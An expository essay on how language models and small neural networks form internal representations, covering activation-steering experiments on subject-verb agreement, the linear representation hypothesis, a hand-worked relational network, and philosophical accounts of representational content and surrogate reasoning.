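# How learned internal representations in AI models support inferences to their outputs

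## From input to output through distributed activations

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output in stages. Each stage computes a list of unlabeled numbers and passes it to the next. Researchers often explain an output by saying that the network represented something along the way, much as psychologists explain what people do by what they believe or perceive. Such explanations have become common for language models, the networks that continue a text by predicting its next word. The claims involved can be quite different, and some are much harder to establish than others.

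A good language model given the words "The key next to the cabinets" will continue with "is" rather than "are", although the noun nearest the verb is plural. The model may have represented the subject as singular, but it may also have learned a pattern specific to the word "key", or "is" may simply be more frequent than "are" in the training text. If the first explanation is right, something inside the model must differ between singular and plural subjects, whatever the noun, and the choice of verb must depend on that difference. Both conditions are easier to check in a network than in a brain, because an experimenter can read and overwrite any intermediate number in the network.

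Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, overwrote activations in six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each model, Schiffman searched the activations at a late stage for directions that both varied considerably across prompts and affected the choice between singular and plural verbs, and one direction stood out. Reversing a model's position along this direction, with the prompt unchanged, made the model favor the plural verb. After "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and the probability of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

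### Layers, activations and the residual stream

The stages are called layers, and the list of numbers (the vector) that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. In the simplest networks a layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W and replaces every negative result with zero:

h = ReLU(xW), where ReLU(n) = max(0, n)

Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The downstream system for an activation is the part of the network that takes that activation as input and computes the output from it.

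Most language models are transformers, which add a twist. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. The layers do not replace this vector. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each layer reads from the current vector through a linear projection and adds its own result back in. The running total is the residual stream:

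stream after layer L = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L

Each token has its own stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, which is how the fact that "key" is singular can reach the end of the prompt, where the model chooses a verb. Other layers, called MLP layers, work on each token's stream separately.

Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. The individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there may be no single number in the stream that stands for "plural", even when the stream as a whole encodes whether the subject is plural.

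The last step turns the stream into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula. Let λ(x) be the final vector for the context x, and let γ(y) be a fixed vector that the model keeps for each token y in its vocabulary. Then

Pr(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

and the choice between two verbs comes down to one number:

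ln [Pr(is) / Pr(are)] = λ(x) · (γ(is) − γ(are))

In the example of the key and the cabinets, Schiffman's reversal changed this number from about +2.1 to about −4.3. The word "key" can affect the verb only through λ(x), because nothing else in the formula depends on the prompt.

### Why concepts rarely sit in single units

A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of a layer's activation. The most obvious way to store concepts is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and granted that it is easy to understand, since the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each concept involves many units and each unit takes part in many concepts, which lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe as a "many-to-many relationship". Ten on-off units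 can represent ten things if each thing has its own unit. If each thing instead has its own pattern across the units, they can represent 1,024 things, though only one at a time.

Training doesn't push towards the local scheme either. It compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *Proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) observed that this procedure never specifies values for the hidden units, the ones between input and output. Any internal code will do if the later weights can produce the desired output from it. In a residual stream, a code with one concept per coordinate is one of infinitely many possible orientations.

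The residual stream also has limited space. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and all of them have to communicate through it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks cope by giving concepts overlapping patterns, so they can store more concepts than they have units. Individual units then respond to several concepts at once, which makes them poorly suited to experiments.

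If concepts do not sit in units, they might be directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write down, an activation is a sum with one vector for each concept present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The further the activation h extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation might extend far along directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak at the same time.

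The linear representation hypothesis is popular but rather imprecise. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features that networks use are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples: two language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some small recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any nonlinear feature can be treated as an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses rather than one.

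Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general question with one about a single feature, in a given model, at a given location and on a given set of inputs. A feature f has a linear representation there if some matrix W and vector b make Wh + b predict f(x) with an average error below a stated tolerance, where h is the model's activation at that location on input x. The choice of inputs can change the result. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in an early test by adding and subtracting vectors, but under 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues also insist that this definition covers only the formation of a representation. Whether the model then uses it is a separate claim that needs an intervention to test.

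Subject number is among the features with the best evidence on both counts. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, worked with BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. They found a few directions b₁ to bₖ that separate singular from plural subjects, measured an activation's coordinates λ₁ to λₖ along them, and pushed the activation the other way:

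h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

Setting α = 1 removes the number information, and α = 2 reflects the activation to the opposite side. In the strongest setting, with eight directions and α = 5, Hao and Linzen changed the activations of every token at the eighth layer, and BERT's share of correct verbs fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. Changing only the subject's activation left 57.5% of the verbs correct, so the information was spread across the sentence as well as across the units. One concern is that α = 5 moves the coordinates to the opposite side at four times their original distance, perhaps further than any real sentence would.

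Schiffman's result needs only one direction per model. The measure is the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher plural-verb score than a singular prompt, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Keeping only that direction left the measure at 0.91 or more, and removing it lowered the measure to 0.25 or less. If removal had only erased the subject's number, the measure should have fallen to about 0.5, so something in what remained favored the wrong verb.

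The plain sum of concept vectors also runs into trouble with the key and the cabinets. Add up vectors for "key", "cabinet", "singular" and "plural", and the total is the same for "The keys next to the cabinet". Zhang and McCoy make the point with digits: a sum of vectors for 2, 1 and 7 cannot tell the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Their remedy is Smolensky's tensor product representation, which multiplies each content (a filler f) by a vector for the place it occupies (a role r) before adding:

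h = f(singular) ⊗ r(subject) + f(plural) ⊗ r(other noun)

If the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector u whose dot product with r(subject) is 1 and with r(other noun) is 0. Multiplying h by u then returns f(singular). This readout is still linear, so this extends the idea of linear structure.

Zhang and McCoy fitted such formulas to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse digit sequences. When they replaced the network's own vector with the formula's, the network still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. For simple subject–verb–object sentences in three larger language models, the formula accounted for over 60% of the variation in the activations. That is a respectable fit, but much of the variation remains unexplained, and accounting for variation is weaker evidence than a successful replacement.

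### A network small enough to run by hand

It is hard to tell what any of these results establish in large models, because nobody knows independently what those models compute. We do know this for the following tiny network, adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, and its task is to determine whether the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) stand in the same relation, meaning that the two values are equal in both pairs or different in both. Psychologists use tasks of this form to test infants and animals for abstract thought.

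Layer 1 has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Write a for h₁ + h₂, which equals |x₁ − x₂|, and b for h₃ + h₄, which equals |x₃ − x₄|. So a is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it matches, and b does the same for the second pair. Layer 2 computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output weights these four numbers by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

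y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

The answer is "same relation" when y = 0 and "different relation" otherwise. Three inputs show how it runs.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | Layer 1 | a, b | Layer 2 | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |

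The remaining case, a = 0 and b = 1, also gives 0.01, so the network answers all sixteen possible inputs correctly. The term |a − b| alone would be enough for this. The terms with 0.99 only reduce the output for unlike relations from 1 to 0.01, but their sign matters because with +0.99, two unequal pairs would give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer.

No single unit in layer 1 is enough to tell whether x₁ equals x₂. For example, h₁ is 0 when they are equal, but also when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Layer 1 represents whether they are equal along the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), since moving along it changes h₁ + h₂. The direction (1, −1, 0, 0) represents which input is on when they differ, because h₁ − h₂ equals x₁ − x₂. Layer 2 weights h₁ and h₂ equally, so it receives their sum but not their difference.

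Networks that learn the task are less neatly organized than this hand-made one. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of hidden units in a trained network matched the two relations, which they found only after rotating the hidden layer's vector space.

### Four claims about an internal state

Someone who says the model wrote "is" because it represented the subject as singular may be claiming any of the following about a state inside the model.

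1. The state carries information. Its value varies with some property of the input, so that anyone who knew the value could infer the property better than by guessing.
2. The network uses the information: changing it in the activation changes what the downstream system does in the way its content predicts. Carrying information does not guarantee this, since layer 1 of the small network carries the information which of x₁ and x₂ is on, and yet swapping the values of h₁ and h₂ never alters an answer.
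3. The state mediates an effect, which means that a particular effect of the input on the output passes through it. Use does not guarantee this, since the small network uses h₁ and h₂ to compare the pairs, and yet a change in x₃ reaches the output entirely through h₃ and h₄.
4. The state licenses the output: if its content is true, the output is a correct one to give for the task. Mediation does not guarantee this, since a model that matched its verbs to the nearest noun would write "are" after "The key next to the cabinets" by way of a state whose content, that the nearest noun is plural, is perfectly true.

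## When an internal state counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers usually call any activation a "representation" of the input, without checking any of the four claims above. The word then means little more than "intermediate result". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think this usage serves engineers well. However, it makes for poor explanations. If every activation is a representation, then explaining the word "is" by saying that the model represented the subject only tells us that the model computed something on the way, which we already knew.

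Philosophers of cognitive science call an internal state a representation when what the state is about helps explain what the system does. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that such an explanation supports a counterfactual, namely that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the relevant property. Calling a state a representation is a claim about a part of the system, such as a layer, and does not require conscious thought or belief.

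The vehicle of a representation is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ are a vehicle, and a possible content is that x₁ and x₂ differ. Only the vehicle has causal effects, since layer 2 adds and subtracts the numbers it receives regardless of what they represent. One vehicle can also have several contents. For example, h₁ and h₂ indicate which input is on when the inputs differ. An account of representation therefore has to determine whether a state has content and, if so, which content it has.

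### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding starts from a system S that performs a task D. The task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She cuts the system in two at some layer: the upstream system encodes an input s as an activation h(s), and the downstream system decodes h(s) into the output S(s). Z stands for a property of the input, such as the number of its subject. The candidate vehicle is h(D), the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs. A single activation will not do, because a list of numbers is informative only to someone who knows which lists go with which inputs. She then proposes three criteria for saying that h(D) represents Z:

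- Information: h(D) carries information about Z.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: h(s) could, at least in principle, be wrong about Z.

These are not meant as a complete theory. Many philosophers accept some version of each, and Harding adds a way to test them.

For Information, the test is whether a probe can predict Z from the activations of new inputs. The reasoning uses the standard measure of shared information:

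I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before the activation h is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected cross-entropy cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a value well below H(Z) guarantees that the activations carry a good deal of information about Z.

Use is harder to test. The idea is to reduce the information that h(s) carries about Z, keep everything else in h(s) as it was, and see whether the output gets worse. Harding calls this an "ablate" intervention. The trouble is that nobody knows how the downstream system decodes Z, since it processes many properties at once and need not compute an explicit label for any of them. So she uses probes as stand-ins, and admits only accurate probes that plausibly resemble what the downstream system could do. If that system is linear, the probes must be linear too. An edit a then has to make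 every such probe g less certain:

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

It is just as important that an experiment leaves other information in the model unchanged. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". Suppose an experimenter removes the information about grammatical number, and BERT no longer prefers "waves" to "wave". This could be evidence that BERT uses number, but the edit may also have garbled the information about which words depend on which, and that alone could have changed BERT's preference. Harding therefore also requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions before and after the edit. No experiment can check every property or probe, and she accepts that evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

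The small network shows how this works and raises a complication. We can ablate the information about whether x₁ and x₂ differ by shifting h₁ and h₂ by equal amounts until they add up to ½, halfway between the values for "match" and "differ". A nonlinear probe could still recover the answer from h₁ − h₂, which the shift preserves, but layer 2 never receives that difference, so such a probe is not a plausible stand-in for layer 2. After the shift, the network is wrong on the eight of its sixteen inputs where x₁ equals x₂, which is no better than guessing. It still gets the other eight right because it now treats x₁ and x₂ as differing on every input, and on those eight they do differ. Harding defines Use one input at a time, so if the task scores only right and wrong answers, her definition implies that the network does not use the information on the eight inputs it still gets right. That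 seems mistaken, which is a reason to apply the test to the task as a whole.

The test for misrepresentation is a "correct" intervention, which edits the activation to move the probes' predictions towards the true value of Z, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves, the original activation misrepresented Z. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT has been further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb, and tests this by editing the activation until the probes lean towards "noun". If the explanation is right about that activation, BERT should now give a higher probability to "grammatical". A model whose activations carried no information about parts of speech could make the same mistake without misrepresenting anything.

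The small network makes no errors, so showing misrepresentation requires damaging it. Suppose h₂ is stuck at 0. On the input 0, 1, 0, 0, all of layer 1 is now 0, and the network wrongly outputs "same". Raising h₁ + h₂ to 1 gives y = 0.01 and the right answer, "different". With all inputs equally likely, layer 1 still carries about 0.31 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit, about whether the first pair differs. So the activation passes the test for misrepresentation while retaining some of the information.

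### What fixes the content

With h₂ stuck, h₁ + h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is on and x₂ is off, so one could instead say that the state represents that condition. On that reading, the state is never wrong, and the fault lies in the later layers, which use it as if it represented equality.

This is a version of what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren illustrate it with a brain state that dogs normally cause. If a horse in poor light causes the same state, we want to say that the state misrepresents a horse as a dog. But if content is whatever reliably causes the state, then the content is "dog, or horse in poor light", and no error has occurred. The problem is worse because the state also correlates with intermediate links in the causal chain, such as a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina.

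Teleosemantic theories address this by adding a state's function, meaning what the state is for. Fred Dretske's theory builds on the information a state carries. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gains this function when evolution or learning gives it control over behavior because of what it indicates. Ruth Millikan focuses instead on the consumer, the downstream system that acts on the state. On her view, the state's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the normal way.

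Some cells in a frog's brain respond to small dark moving spots and trigger a snap of the tongue. A theory based on indication tends to assign this response the content "small, dark, moving thing", while Millikan's theory assigns it the content "food", because snapping helps the frog only when it catches food. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that researchers have known the causal role of these cells for decades and still debate their content.

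Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics is the theory closest to Harding's criteria. In this theory, a system's task function is an outcome that it produces robustly and that selection or learning has stabilized. A state's content is the correlation (or the match in structure) that helps explain how the system performs that function. The damaged network's task is still to compare the two pairs, and it still gets twelve inputs right partly because h₁ + h₂ tends to be 0 when x₁ and x₂ match. A sum of 0 therefore means "match", which is false for the input 0, 1, 0, 0.

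In a language model, training plays the part of selection. Engineers write down the objective that training optimizes, which makes functions easier to identify than in animals, but a modern model goes through several stages of training. During pre-training on next-word prediction, a state that tracks subject number has an obvious function, which is to lower the error on verbs. Fine-tuning introduces a new objective and may give an existing state a new use. In the "waltzes" example, any states that track parts of speech probably formed during pre-training, while the grammaticality judgment they now feed into came later.

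Learning from examples in the prompt is the hard case because it changes no weights. Harding leaves open whether it counts as stabilizing anything, and adds that selection also works on whole models, since less successful ones soon fall out of use. One could say that pre-training selected the general ability to learn from a prompt, and that the states produced by this ability inherit their functions from it. Millikan allows something similar for the chameleon, whose skin can have the function of matching a background that no chameleon has met before. This extension seems reasonable, though it makes the function of any particular state less definite.

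Theories that make content depend on history also face the problem of Donald Davidson's "Swampman," an exact copy of a human being assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary or personal past, so on classical teleosemantics its states have no content. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts that they have none at first, but thinks they acquire it as Swampman interacts with its surroundings and feedback stabilizes what works. If someone chose the small network's weights by rolling dice and happened to get the right numbers, every probe and intervention would give the same results as before. Harding's tests stipulate the task, so they cannot settle whether history matters to content.

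Any theory will probably leave some cases indeterminate. Harding accepts that if no edit to a state can change its information about one property without changing its information about another, there is no fact about which property the state represents. Subject number may be such a case near a model's output, where "the subject is singular" and "the next verb is singular" are either both true or both false for almost every ordinary sentence.

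The same problem limits what comparisons between models can show. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that as models get larger, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. Landau and Keren object that two models can organize their inputs alike without this determining what either model's states are about. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues that corrected for chance similarity, which grows with model size, and found that much of the likeness disappeared.

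### Causes, parts and potential use

The philosopher William Ramsey has complained that researchers now call anything between a network's input and its output a representation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes his remark that the representational theory of mind is becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". The current in a doorbell circuit carries information that someone is at the door, and it makes the chime sound. Calling the current a representation of a visitor adds nothing to a description of the circuit, but Harding's criteria may not exclude it. Cutting the current stops the chime, and when a child presses the button and runs away, cutting it would improve the output, because no one is at the door.

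The best reply is that describing a state by its content has to simplify the explanation. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. A description of its nerves and muscles will be different each time, but a representation of the feeder's location explains all the cases together. Subject number works in the same way. The strings "key", "dog" and "theory" have few letters in common, but one state can explain the verb form after each of them. A doorbell has only one causal route, so describing it in terms of content simplifies little. This makes the difference between representations and mere causes one of degree, which may not satisfy Ramsey. A more demanding answer requires the system to draw conclusions about an object by working on a state that stands in for it.

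Another objection grants that deep networks represent things, but only as wholes. Duede (2023) defends a cautious version in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. In an ordinary regression model, nearly every variable stands for some aspect of the thing modeled. By contrast, physicists have simulated fluids as particles hopping on a grid, which captures the large-scale flow but distorts nearly everything about the makeup of real fluids. Duede groups deep networks with such highly idealized models. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but the evidence does not justify a general belief that their units, layers and weights stand for separate aspects of it.

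Duede asks how well a network mirrors its target, as a scientific model does. He grants that deep networks are representational in the functional sense that AI researchers and neuroscientists use, but his warning still applies to anyone who interprets a part of a network. Schiffman's experiments answer it fairly well for subject number, since a direction is a separable part of an activation even if no unit is. Hao and Linzen's results are less clear, because in BERT the information was spread across the sentence. Success with one grammatical feature is weak evidence about others, so Duede's caution remains a sensible default where nobody has done such experiments.

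Researchers also disagree about whether a state must be in use to count as a representation. Baker and colleagues distinguish three standards and do not choose between them. The loosest counts any state that carries information. This standard cannot account for misrepresentation. For example, prism glasses make people reach to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual system carries as much information about its position as before. A stricter standard requires the information to be usable, which means relevant to the system's goals, in a format that a later stage could decode, or both. The strictest requires the state to affect later processing or behavior.

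Usability is enough for some purposes. An engineer adapting a network to a new task needs information in a convenient format, whether or not the network currently uses it. Baker and colleagues mention an image classifier whose middle layers encode an object's pose in linear form, even though it was trained only to identify the right category. But a usable state explains at most how a system might work. In the small network, h₁ − h₂ explains none of the answers, although it is in a usable format. To explain an output, a state must actually be used. Even that is not sufficient, because a state's effect can be well established while its content remains in doubt, as in the frog example.

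### The case that language models have representations

Yetman argues that language models have representations in the strong sense. In his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. He claims only that these conditions are jointly sufficient.

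Unlike Harding, he does not tie representation to a particular task, because a map of Toronto helps to explain every trip its owner makes across the city. He also drops the misrepresentation criterion. A map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly will serve a driver who stays on the highways, and an accurate map will reliably mislead someone who holds it the wrong way round. These examples show that a representation's accuracy doesn't determine whether its user succeeds, which is a problem for Harding's test because it relies on outputs improving when a misrepresentation is corrected. But they don't show that a representation could be incapable of error, since the first map is still wrong about the side streets.

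Yetman argues by ruling out an alternative, the look-up table, which stores inputs with their outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 13, so a model that works this way should fail on inputs unlike its training data. He cites a model trained on the board game Othello and an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) with color names. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired numerical color codes with names, then asked about codes from another part of the spectrum. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they rotated the whole color space, which changed the individual pairings but preserved the relations between colors. It was 13% when they shuffled the pairings randomly.

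A defender of the table could say that the table is fuzzy and groups similar inputs together. Such a system might translate "kitty" as *chaton* because it shares letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups are then themselves representations of features of the input. This preserves his conclusion but makes it less significant, because a system that sorts words by their letters would also have representations, which is close to what worried Ramsey.

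Yetman also concedes that behavior alone never proves that a system has a representation. A driver who reaches a school by a new route may have a map, but she may also have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. Similarly, the color experiment makes a simple look-up table implausible, but it doesn't show what the model uses instead. The argument is much stronger for subject number, because experimenters have changed the internal state and seen the verb change with it.

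### A formal definition of a world model

People who argue about whether language models merely imitate text often ask whether they have a "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the phrase a definition that experiments can test. Take their example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the living room, and a camera α turns it into an image. The network's upstream part f₁ turns the image into an activation, and its downstream part f₂ turns the activation into motor commands. The model M is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The activation contains M if a function g can read the plan off the activation and get the right result, where φ₁ is the function that gives the correct plan for each state w of the room:

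g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

Both g and φ₁ must be simple, for example linear, or something that a person can readily understand. Without this restriction one could pick any function at all as g and call whatever came out a model. Even with it, the definition lets in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add further conditions:

- A world model is learned if no equally simple function can read M directly from the input.
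- It is emergent if no equally simple function can read M from the output.
- It is causal if M determines some varying aspect of the output, and causally complete if it determines all of it.
- It is local if all this holds only for some states of the world.

A linear map of geographical facts found inside a language model may not meet the condition on learning. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some of these facts, so finding one in the model does not by itself show that the network built it.

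The standard example of a causal model is a neuron in a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron tracked the writer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at a low value and positive text when they fixed it at a high value. The neuron is far from a complete model, because sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

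The small network satisfies the main conditions. Here M is the two numbers a and b. M counts as learned, even though a person wrote the weights, because no linear function of the inputs equals |x₁ − x₂|. It is emergent because the answer alone doesn't determine which pairs differ. It is causally complete because a and b determine the output. If a network with four binary inputs can contain a world model, the term implies little about understanding. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are weak and cover only the state of the world, not the effects of actions.

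Subject number, by contrast, is not emergent when the verb comes next, because comparing the model's output scores for "is" and "are" reveals it. Finding number inside the model is therefore less surprising, but the state can still count as a representation, since neither Harding nor Yetman requires representations to be emergent.

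## Representations as tools for inference

A more demanding answer to Ramsey's complaint is that a system must be able to reason with its representations in place of the things they represent. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the classic statement of this idea, Kenneth Craik proposed that an animal carries in its head a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and its own possible actions, so that it can try out an action on the model before taking it. The model need not look like what it represents. One of Craik's examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that rises and falls in the same pattern as the sea.

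### Reasoning with a stand-in

Surrogate reasoning means drawing conclusions about one thing by working with another that stands in for it. Pesonen (2026) notes in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* that scientists resort to it when their target is too large, small, distant or complex to study directly.

Maps are a familiar case. A surveyor finds that a bridge lies 3 km north of a church, and a mill 4 km east of the bridge. She draws this at a scale of 1:50,000, with the bridge 6 cm above the church and the mill 8 cm to the right of the bridge. Then she lays a ruler between the church and the mill, reads 10 cm, and concludes that they are 5 km apart. She never measured that distance. The geometry of the paper supplied it, because distances on the map are in fixed proportion to distances on the ground:

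ground distance between p and q = 50,000 × map distance between m(p) and m(q)

Here m(p) is the point on the map that stands for the place p. In a 1991 paper on structural representation, Chris Swoyer argued that surrogate reasoning works because of this kind of match. The map preserves relations among the places, so a conclusion about the marks translates into a conclusion about the places. The inference fails where the map doesn't preserve the relevant relation. For example, no flat map preserves all distances on a sphere, so the surveyor would get the wrong distance if she used her ruler to measure across an ocean.

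In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle called a statement of law an "inference ticket" because it licenses people to infer some factual statements from others. The scale of the map is a ticket in this sense, since it entitles the surveyor to infer a distance on the ground from a reading on the ruler. People can be entitled to an inference without making it, or make one without being entitled to it, and both cases have counterparts in networks.

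A match in structure is not enough for representation. The surveyor's three dots would fit three places in Peru equally well if those places were the same distances apart, but her map isn't about Peru. Mauricio Suárez thinks a match isn't necessary either. Astobiza (2025), in *Neural representations*, reports the two conditions Suárez uses instead. The map must have representational force, which means the practice of using it directs people to a particular target. It must also allow competent users to draw specific inferences about that target. Similarity may make the inferences more accurate, but on this view it isn't part of what makes one thing represent another.

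Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, define representation by inference alone. For them, a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. They discuss the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for the numbers of prey (x) and predators (y):

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Both numbers hold steady when y = α/β and x = γ/δ. So if the prey breed twice as fast (α doubles), the steady number of predators doubles while the steady number of prey stays the same, which few people would guess. To conclude anything about hares and lynxes from this algebra, ecologists have to justify reading x and y as populations, a step Khalifa and colleagues call characterization. Ecologists have long argued about the term αx, which lets the prey multiply without limit when there are no predators.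 They must also derive the result correctly, show that the model is relevant to the question, measure its parameters, and make sure that no known fact undermines the conclusion.

### Content from inferential role

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom explained the content of language by starting with inference. Brandom contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at the same things. Only the person treats "red" as a reason to say "colored" and a reason not to say "green". The report gets its content from these links to other claims. In Ned Block's conceptual role semantics (1986), the content of a mental state similarly depends on how it mediates between perception, other mental states and behavior.

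The view that a representation's content depends on its role in inference appeals to people who think that language models grasp meanings. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that text is rich evidence of how concepts relate to each other, so a model could learn conceptual roles without direct contact with the world. The phrase "perpetual motion machine", for example, is meaningful although no such machine exists. Millière and Buckner also list several problems with the view. If every inference contributes to content, then revising one belief may change the meaning of all the others. It is hard to derive truth conditions from relations among symbols. And the correlations that a model learns may only simulate inferential roles, because inferences, unlike correlations, are governed by norms.

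The small network shows why a representation's role in later inference may not be enough to determine its content. Here a and b are each 0 or 1, and the answer depends only on whether they are equal. Replacing a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b therefore leaves every answer the same. So the later layers' behavior doesn't determine whether a = 1 means that the first pair differs or that it matches. To determine that, we have to look at layer 1, which produces a = 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ.

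Block's theory likewise had two factors, inferential role and causal links to the world. Pesonen repeats a standard objection to it. If the two factors always agree, one is redundant, and if they disagree, the theory doesn't determine which one fixes the referent. The two factors disagree in the damaged network, where h₂ is stuck at 0, because the causes of h₁ + h₂ = 1 suggest one content and its effects another.

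### Who draws the inference

Suárez's second condition mentions competent users, and an activation can have at least three kinds of user. Scientists use activations and outputs to learn about the world. Interpretability researchers use an activation to predict what the network will output. The downstream layers use the activation to compute that output.

An activation that helps one of these users may mislead another. On the input 0, 1, 0, 0, the damaged network wrongly answers "same". A scientist who reads h₁ + h₂ = 0 as a fact about the inputs wrongly concludes that x₁ equals x₂, while an interpretability researcher who knows the later weights correctly concludes that the network will answer "same". Anyone who claims that an activation supports an inference should therefore specify who draws the inference and what it is about.

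A layer can use a representation without understanding it. Layer 2 subtracts b from a, as it would with any two numbers, and it counts as a user because this fixed response produces right answers, thanks to the way a and b depend on the inputs. One objection is that a reader inside the network would need representations of its own, which would need another reader, and so on forever. But this regress only starts if the reader has to understand what it reads. Daniel Dennett argued that homunculi, the little readers inside a system, are harmless in an explanation as long as each is stupider than the system it helps to explain, and a layer that only subtracts meets that condition.

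One problem is that very simple systems then count as users. Even a door chime would qualify, because it has a fixed response that suits the presence of visitors. The small network does a little more than the chime, because the effect of a depends on b. Raising a from 0 to 1 changes the answer from "same" to "different" when b is 0, but from "different" to "same" when b is 1. The network also works on a and b instead of the original pairs, much as the surveyor uses a ruler instead of walking, so it does surrogate reasoning in a minimal sense.

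Craik's animal does more, since it tries out in its head actions it hasn't taken. Millière and Buckner draw a similar distinction for the model trained on Othello. Its internal record of the board guides its next move, but there is no evidence it uses this record to play out future moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets a standard between these two that requires no human user. By this standard, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks deep networks often meet this standard, though their understanding tends to be fragmented.

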